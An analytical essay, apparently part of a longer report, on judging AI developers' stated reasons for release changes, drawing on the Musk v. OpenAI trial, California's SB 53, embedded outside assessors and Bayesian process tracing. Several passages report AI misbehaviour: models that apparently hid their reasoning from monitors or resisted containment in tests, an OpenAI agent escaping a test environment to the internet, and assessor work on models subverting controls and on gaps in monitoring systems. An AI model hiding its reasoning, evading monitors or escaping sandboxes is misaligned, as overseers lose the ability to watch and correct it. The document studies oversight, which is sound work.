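Toner's evidence was mostly about what the directors knew. She found out about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) also reports her view that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. An early review by that board may therefore have been less rigorous than the board's name suggests.

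Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT's release. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and some of her answers in court differed slightly from those in her deposition. Her word alone would be weak evidence, but Toner's account supports her on this point.

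### The replies and the verdict

Altman testified on May 12 that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest, and he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Associated Press).

WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* gives more of the exchange. Altman said he was sure he had been untruthful at some time in his life, but he denied lying to advance his business interests and said he did not think he had misled people he did business with. When Molo went through former colleagues' accusations one by one, Altman asked him to cite the testimony and said he was unaware of some of the allegations. Neither article reports him answering Murati's specific claim about the legal department. That counts only slightly in her favour,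 since any witness facing a hostile lawyer has reason to say as little as possible.

OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to xAI. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that Musk had quit after his co-founders refused to give him control or let Tesla absorb OpenAI. Its lawyer William Savitt suggested in court that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* noted that Musk admitted he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them.

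Musk competes with OpenAI, which is a good reason to distrust his own account of the company. His competing interest matters less for Murati's account, because she gave it years before the trial and Musk was not its source. But his lawyers chose which witnesses to call and which parts of the depositions to show, so the jury would have heard more about reviews that went wrong than ones that went well.

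The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't mean that the jurors disbelieved Murati. They had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had wronged Musk and the charity, and they could reject his claims without deciding what Altman had said about a safety review. Shortly before the verdict, WIRED reported that Musk had probably filed too late, and his claims could fail for that reason even if every witness for them was truthful.

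### What unnamed staff told Axios in November 2026

The trial produced named witnesses and old documents about events in 2022 and 2023. For more recent events, readers mostly have anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. It cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

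The sources said these models were hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for human monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones, while others believed the problems were fixable. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

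An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security.

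Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and a single disgruntled employee can't have invented it. Many of the employees probably own shares that could lose value if releases slow down, so they would be warning against their own financial interest. But some sources work outside the companies, and Mills doesn't say how many saw the tests firsthand. Colleagues in the same debate also influence one another. The article quotes no internal documents, and no lawyer has questioned the sources.

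Both companies replied, and neither denied that the debate was taking place. The article is therefore good evidence that many insiders were worried, but weaker evidence that the models can't be made safe. The fear that executives will put profit first is a prediction about decisions they haven't yet made.

The report is weakest on why any release changed. It doesn't identify a model that either company had planned to release on a specific date and then held back because of a specific test. The most specific statement about a delay came from Anthropic's spokesperson, so it is still a self-report.

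### What keeps insiders quiet

Staff at most AI companies sign confidentiality terms, and many hold valuable shares. For a time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that restricted criticism of the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he gave up his equity to avoid being bound by the agreement. According to Fortune (2024), Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, but that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about it.

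Current employees can also lose their jobs. The people who described the rushed tests of GPT-4o stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Even Sutskever, a director, sent his memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

As a result, most people who speak on the record have already left the company, and what they know is often out of date. Campbell had been gone for more than a year when she testified. The people who know most about a release that changed last month usually still work there and risk the most by speaking.

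Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at developers of the most advanced models. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting serious dangers, or use contracts or policies to stop such reports. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. They may report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

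Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on what they are doing about it. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These rules will help officials more than outside readers. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, and it leaves out most engineers, salespeople and contractors. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected crimes or breaches of regulations to the authorities, but many bad decisions are legal. For example, an employee might know that the company blamed safety for a delay caused by a chip shortage. SB 53 would protect a report about this only if it covered the employee's job and the false explanation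 broke the law, such as by misleading the public about a catastrophic risk.

### Breaches of process and reasons for a change

Most of these accounts concern whether OpenAI followed its own procedures. If Murati is right in every detail, Altman misdescribed the legal department's view, she sent GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board, and OpenAI released it. That would show something about how the company's leaders treated a safety rule in 2023, but not whether the review delayed the model or led OpenAI to add a safeguard.

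Such evidence can still affect how much a reader should trust a card. When OpenAI writes that an internal group reviewed a model, a reader who knows about Murati's evidence has reason to ask when the review happened and what it changed. But OpenAI has since set up the Safety Advisory Group and published rules for its work, and many of the people involved have left, so a dispute from 2023 is weak evidence about a card from 2026.

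An account of how a decision was made can also rule out a cause. If Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, her judgment of its safety can't have influenced the date or terms of the launch. The same goes for any other director OpenAI hadn't told in advance.

The insiders who spoke about GPT-4o came closer to explaining a decision because they described choices the company had. They said it had an earlier version to fall back on and warnings about flattery that it could have heeded. To explain a delay or a restriction in the same way, an insider would have to know what release the company had planned, what else it considered, and which reasons the people in charge gave one another before the announcement. Internal messages from that period would be the best support for such an account.

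## What legal duties and outside assessors add

Leaks and lawsuits reveal information by chance, but developers' accounts now also face two checks that are more regular. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to report on their models, and outside assessors have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. An analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law is much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

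The reporting rules are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of one, no later than the day it deploys the model. The report has to include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise:

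- their assessments of catastrophic risk (broadly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage);
- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps they took under their own safety framework.

A system card that covers all this counts as the report.

Under these rules, Google would have had trouble defending its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. SB 53 treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the release is mainly to develop or evaluate the model. It would have been hard to argue that an "experimental" release open to hundreds of millions of people was mainly for evaluation. The first card's content would also have fallen short, because it gave no results from the dangerous-capability tests.

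Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These duties make a voluntary policy binding, although the developer still writes it.

The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. Neither ban is limited to the transparency report, so both appear to cover blog posts and interviews too. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

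Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could compare the published and unredacted versions years after the release.

### How much the penalty adds

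California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as a large developer, one such penalty is at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. The largest developers would hardly notice the money and would mind the publicity more. A court case could also force them to hand over internal messages.

Liability helps most with claims that the developer's own records could disprove. If a company writes that it finished a test before launch, a log with a later date would prove that false, and the company's lawyers know this. Liability does much less for a judgment such as "we consider the remaining risk acceptable", because it would be hard to prove that nobody at the company honestly held it.

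A stated reason for a release change falls somewhere between the two. If a developer blames a model's dangerous hacking skills for a delay that it knows a chip shortage caused, that could be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it falsely says that it wanted a simpler range of products, the ban probably wouldn't apply unless the false reason hid a catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception protects executives who wrongly but reasonably believe that the hacking tests caused the delay. SB 53 is therefore a reason to trust safety explanations slightly more, mainly because it guards against deliberate lies.

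### Reports that go to officials

Some of the most relevant information goes only to governments. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could cover a model that a company uses but has decided not to sell, and which may have no system card. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, as are reports of safety incidents. The office will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

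Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice promise that, before they put a model on the European market, they will send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. In the report, they must justify accepting the model's risks and give the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also describe how they decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

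This is much closer to what a reader of system cards wants to know. But the public gets at most a summary, which companies have to publish only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The EU's penalties are also heavier, so the stronger liability applies to a document that outsiders can't read. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include supplying misleading information when the Commission asks for it.

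| Document | When it is due | Who reads it | Must it explain a decision to release? | Must it explain a delay or cancellation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | By the day of deployment | The public | No | No |
| SB 53 summary on internal use | Normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| EU model report | Before the model goes on the market | The AI Office | Yes | No |

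None of these duties plainly requires a developer to explain why it delayed or cancelled a model. The transparency report and the EU model report become due only when the company goes ahead with a release. A developer that postpones a model for six months can publish a complete and truthful report on release day without mentioning the original date, and one that abandons a model does not have to publish a report on it.

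### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a rule

An early dispute over SB 53 shows that it can be hard to establish even whether a developer followed its own framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the company's first to reach High capability in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then released the model without misalignment safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

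*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws. OpenAI said its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had clarified the meaning in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. According to the card, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy. It based this on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

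If the safeguards were missing, as the Midas Project alleges, OpenAI complied only if both claims in its defence are true: the framework required the safeguards solely for autonomous models, and GPT-5.3-Codex was not one. Someone who thought the first claim 60 percent likely and the second 80 percent likely, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that OpenAI complied at 48 percent (0.6 × 0.8), even though they thought each claim more likely true than false.

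Critics disputed both. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

That last objection matters most to anyone using the card as evidence. Developers normally use a card to report how a model measured up to a rule they wrote earlier. Here OpenAI explained what the rule meant in the same document as the result, when it already knew which reading would let it release the model without the extra safeguards. It would have had reason to give that explanation whether or not it had originally intended that meaning, so the explanation is almost no evidence of what the rule meant before. Notes from when OpenAI drafted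 the framework would be much better evidence, as would its treatment of an earlier model in a similar position.

OpenAI may still be right. Rules for situations nobody has yet faced often have gaps, and publishing an interpretation is more honest than applying it silently. But SB 53 already lets a company change its framework by publishing the new version with a justification. OpenAI should have done that if the sentence in the card altered the rule rather than explained it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires very little of companies, because they can choose their own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as they don't break it or lie about it.

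If OpenAI's reading was honest and reasonable but wrong, the good-faith exception would keep its claim to have complied from being an unlawful false statement. But the exception covers only statements, and the same section of the code has no similar exception to the duty to comply with the framework. In principle, OpenAI could still have broken the law by failing to comply.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny any investigation, so its response is not evidence for either side.

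State officials have also questioned OpenAI directly about safety testing. In August 2026, several states' attorneys general wrote to the company after one of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and reached the internet, which led to the security incident at Hugging Face. They wrote, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was secure and isolated. They cited reports by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, so at that stage even law enforcement officials were relying partly on the press.

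### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors may learn more than officials do, because they understand the tests and can examine the models themselves. Until recently they mostly worked from a distance and depended on the developer for anything a test could not reveal. Before the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident that its test results were not misleading, but that confidence depended on the accuracy of answers from the company it was assessing.

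In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research gave another reason for wanting more access. It argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some of it could help attackers or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other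 organisations.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-like access too. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that examines their internal workings.

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Main limits on publication |
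|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and their development | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo needs confirmation for what employees tell it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
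| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The OpenAI assessments are narrower, and those with a stated length are short. Six Apollo Research staff will work at OpenAI for four months, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December. Before starting work, Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, which contradicted the chief executive's promise.

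In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, similarly complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

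OpenAI told NPR that such work had no established standards and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who had earlier criticised the o1 card, considered the partners credible and the investigations valuable in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to arrange them, but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

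The assessors' independence also varies. Transluce, a non-profit, takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a company that OpenAI might want to buy has a different relationship with OpenAI than a non-profit that takes no fee.

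### Who controls what the assessors publish

What a developer redacts from an outside report matters more than how many redactions it makes. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the removed material, which included some detail about the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1. None of it had affected METR's conclusions. A reader who knows this can rely on the published report almost as much as on the full one.

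METR's first large report on its work at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had far heavier redactions. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence, though the table shows how much of the important evidence they can't check.

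Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a launch slipped because of a bug in the payment system, while OpenAI has publicly blamed safety tests. Apollo would need a document or OpenAI's confirmation to report this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing rumors, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence most likely to contradict its public account.

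Developers can also influence when assessors publish their findings. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible when an assessor has found a weakness that attackers could use. But a reader who sees the finding two months after a launch can't tell whether OpenAI knew about it before the launch, unless the assessor also publishes the date it told the company.

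Transluce's agreement makes up for some of these limits. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can raise disagreements there, so the directors may learn about problems in models that the public has never heard of. It will also report publicly which requests for access OpenAI declined.

### What outside reviews have confirmed and corrected

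So far the most useful outside reviews have been of Anthropic's risk reports, not its system cards. METR began with a pilot in 2025 and reported that Anthropic gave it unredacted internal material, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees (METR, 2025). In early 2026 it reviewed two successive versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

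METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report from that February, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey. If nine out of ten people say no and the tenth leaves the question blank, reporting ten noes suggests that everyone answered.

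METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That evidence can't have influenced Anthropic's decision to release the model. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but casts doubt on the argument Anthropic published for it. Anthropic may have had better evidence at the time that it left out of the report.

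METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version and also reviewed the planned changes. It advised readers to use its original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. Someone who read only the corrected report would not know what Anthropic got wrong.

In November, METR (2026) published its review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date.

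Access to the private version of the August report seems to have been particularly useful. According to the commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

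The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out the company's doubt, which mattered because the estimate was so close to two. Readers couldn't have discovered this from the public report alone, but METR had read both versions and was able to report the omission despite the redactions. This is the clearest case so far of an assessor showing that a developer was less certain in private than in public.

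METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Both exercises confirmed that the company has a monitoring system and revealed new vulnerabilities in it, but they covered internal use, not the safeguards on publicly available models.

### Access to release decisions

All these reviews cover models, safeguards and the developer's arguments about risk. An assessor trying to learn why a release changed would gain most from seeing the discussion in which executives chose between dates or versions.

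None of the four OpenAI assignments covers that discussion. As Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI's list of what assessors may have access to includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. It does not include discussions with the leadership, which decides on releases. An assessor could establish that a test happened, when it happened and what it found, without learning whether the test mattered to anyone in the final meeting.

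METR's position at Anthropic is more promising because employees hear about launch plans and the reasons for changing them. But most employees don't attend the meetings in which executives approve a release. METR would probably need specific permission to see records of those meetings, or an attendee willing to be interviewed, as it had for some subjects in the 2025 pilot.

Outside assessors can already examine models that never get a system card. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment in which four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed each company as a whole and did not tie the work to any release, so it could have included a model that a developer had decided not to release but still used internally. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose private information. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI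 is stricter, since Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

An assessor could publish useful information about a release decision without revealing any secrets. If a developer attributed a delay to test results, the assessor could ask for the dated recommendation sent to the leadership and state publicly whether it included those results, while keeping the alternatives the leadership considered confidential. Confirmation that it did wouldn't prove that the results caused the delay, but it would show that the reason existed before the announcement, which outsiders can seldom establish for themselves.

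## Judging whether the stated reason was the cause

A company's leaders may have seen a worrying test result and still have delayed the model for another reason. Historians and political scientists face the same difficulty when they ask why a government went to war or passed a reform. They can't rerun the event without one of its possible causes, so they work out what evidence each explanation would have left and look for it. This method is called process tracing, which Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence that researchers choose and analyse in light of their questions and hypotheses.

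### Two tests of an explanation

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out the main tests in 1997. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. Failing the test rules the explanation out, but passing only means it could still be true. Checking dates is a hoop test. For example, the outside tests of the May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came too late to explain Google's March release.

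In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that would be hard to account for if the explanation were false, such as an email from the week of the decision in which the chief executive postpones the launch until engineers have fixed a flaw that the testers found. Such an email would strongly support the safety explanation, but failing to find one would weaken that explanation only a little, because executives often make these decisions in meetings.

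Collier also lists "straws in the wind", which slightly favour an explanation, and "doubly decisive" evidence, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. He warns against applying these categories rigidly, since the same evidence may fit different categories depending on what the researcher already knows.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would do without the categories. They ask how probable the evidence is under each explanation and divide one probability by the other. The result is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how far it should change a reader's mind:

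odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 2 to 1 in favour of an explanation, for example, mean that its probability is two-thirds. The formula also shows when evidence is too weak to be called a "smoking gun". In one published illustration, the supposed smoking gun had a 20 percent chance of being found if the hypothesis was true and a 5 percent chance if it was false. That ratio of 4 to 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 80 percent, which is useful but leaves a one-in-five chance that the hypothesis is wrong.

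When someone makes a claim, Fairfield and Charman treat the fact that the person made it as the evidence, rather than the claim itself. They imagine a president's adviser who says in an interview that Congress passed a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. The rival explanation is that the president's chief of staff bribed members of Congress. The adviser would naturally tell this story if the appeal worked, but would also have good reason to tell it if there were bribes, so the interview does little to separate the two explanations. A developer's stated reason for a delay is the same kind of evidence.

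### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, a developer delays a model and says in its system card that a dangerous test result was the reason. Before opening the card, a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a safety finding caused the delay, meaning that the model would have come out on time without it. The other 60 percent covers all other causes, including commercial motives.

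If a safety finding caused the change, the reader thinks the card would cite safety with probability 0.95. If something else caused it, the reader still puts the probability at 0.70, because safety is a respectable reason and most developers have some worrying result they could mention.

Suppose there were 1,000 delays like this one. A safety finding caused 400 of them, and the card cites safety in 380 of those (400 × 0.95). Something else caused the other 600, and the card cites safety in 420 of those (600 × 0.70). Of the 800 delays in which the card cites safety, a safety finding caused 380, or 47.5 percent. The card therefore raises the reader's estimate only slightly from the initial 40 percent.

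The reader then finds an archived copy of the developer's safety framework, which shows that months before the test, the company had set a threshold at which it would hold a model back. Outside records show that after the model crossed the threshold, the company took a costly step, such as retraining part of the model. The reader thinks evidence like this would turn up with probability 0.6 if the finding caused the delay and 0.1 if it did not.

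| Delays that fit the evidence so far | Safety finding was the cause | Something else was the cause | Chance that it was the safety finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All delays | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| The card cites safety | 380 | 420 | 47.5% |
| The company also set a threshold in advance and took a costly step | 228 | 42 | 84% |

The formula gives the same answer. The starting odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67 to 1. The card's likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, which raises the odds to about 0.90 to 1. The threshold and the costly step have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.1, or 6, which raises the odds to about 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84 percent.

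The system card is weak evidence of why the release changed because a company would probably write much the same thing whatever the cause. This is true even if the company isn't lying.

The answer also depends on the reader's starting probability. The combined likelihood ratio here is about 8, so someone who began at 20 percent would end at 67 percent, and one who began at 60 percent would end at 92 percent. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can publish the ratio and let readers supply their own starting probability. They also suggest that decisive evidence should have a ratio of roughly 1,000, so a reader at 84 percent should still look for more evidence.

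"Something else" is also too vague to have a reliable probability. Fairfield and Charman want researchers to name the rival explanations and judge the evidence against each. In the example, the 60 percent might be split among a chip shortage, a disappointing product and a wish to launch at a better time, at 20 percent each. A company with a chip shortage might admit it fairly readily and cite safety only half the time. A company with a disappointing product would be more reluctant to admit it, and might cite safety 90 percent of the time. If the figure for timing is 70 percent, the average across the three is still 70 percent.

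After reading the card's safety explanation, the reader should think safety a more likely cause than before and a chip shortage less likely, at 12.5 percent. But a competing explanation, that the product was disappointing, also becomes slightly more likely, rising from 20 to 22.5 percent.

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, and Fairfield and Charman concede that any numbers will be somewhat arbitrary. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett (2022) thinks the logic helps even researchers who prefer to use it informally. A reader can ask whether a company would have written the same sentence if the cause had been different.

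### When the evidence overlaps

The example multiplies the two ratios. Fairfield and Charman stress that this is correct only if the second pair of probabilities already takes the card into account. Otherwise the reader may count the same information twice, as when several witnesses are treated as independent but all heard the story from one person.

A developer's system card and its published threshold can provide overlapping evidence, because a company that has published a threshold has a safety reason ready to cite. Suppose safety caused 400 of 1,000 delays, and that 60 percent of those 400 and 10 percent of the other 600 involved both an advance threshold and a costly step. That makes 240 safety delays and 60 others, so a delay with both features has an 80 percent chance of having been caused by safety. If the card cites safety in all 300 cases, reading it doesn't change that estimate.

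The overlap matters far more if the reader knows about the threshold and the costly step only from the company's card. A company that falsely blamed safety for a delay might well describe its precautions generously too. If the probability of such a description without a safety cause is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the final figure is only 58 percent (228 / (228 + 168)). If the company would have been equally likely to write the passage whatever the cause, the reader should stay at 47.5 percent. An archived threshold and a retraining job that someone outside the company can confirm are therefore much stronger evidence than the same facts in the company's summary.

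### What makes a self-report more telling

A self-report is good evidence for a cause if the company would have been unlikely to write it had the cause been different.

A rule that the company set in advance helps the reader judge the stated reason, because it limits the reasons the company can choose from afterwards. The rule has to be definite, and a promise that the company "may consider" a pause is too vague. The company also has to have decided what the rule meant before it saw the result, which was the difficulty with OpenAI's explanation of its framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. Whether the company has followed the rule before matters too. If it released two earlier models that were over the same threshold, the threshold alone doesn't explain why it held back the third.

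Specific results are useful because other people can find mistakes in them. Michael Kimbrough, an accounting professor who has studied how companies explain their earnings, advises managers to support their explanations with as many verifiable details as they can, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2014). But a detailed account of a test mainly shows that the test took place. Details are evidence about the cause only if they concern the decision, such as the original launch date, the day the company abandoned it, and the flaw it wanted to fix before launching. It also helps if the change closely matches the finding, as with OpenAI's filter for images of public figures in DALL·E 3.

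An expensive delay doesn't by itself show that a company's stated reason is true, because the delay costs the same whether the company is waiting for a safety test or for chips. The cost supports the stated reason only if the company would have had no reason to accept it under the rival explanation. If the chips arrive on June 1 and the company leaves them idle until June 20 while it finishes a safety test, a chip shortage can't explain those 19 days.

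An admission against interest is usually believable, because companies seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves. For example, OpenAI said it had released the version of GPT-4o that flattered users despite some testers' unease. But the reader has to judge whether an admission really is against the company's interest, since a model's dangerous skill at hacking may also be a selling point. An admission of something journalists are about to publish may be just as true, but it is weaker evidence of candour.

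Records that the speaker doesn't control are the best protection against a story constructed later. They include outside testers' notes of when they received a model, archived web pages, emails that customers kept, and lawsuit exhibits.

### When several reasons were each enough

A company can have two good reasons for the same delay. Suppose a company plans to launch a model on June 1. Engineers won't finish repairing a safety flaw until June 20, and the chips needed to serve customers won't arrive until July 1. The company launches on July 1 and says it delayed the model for safety.

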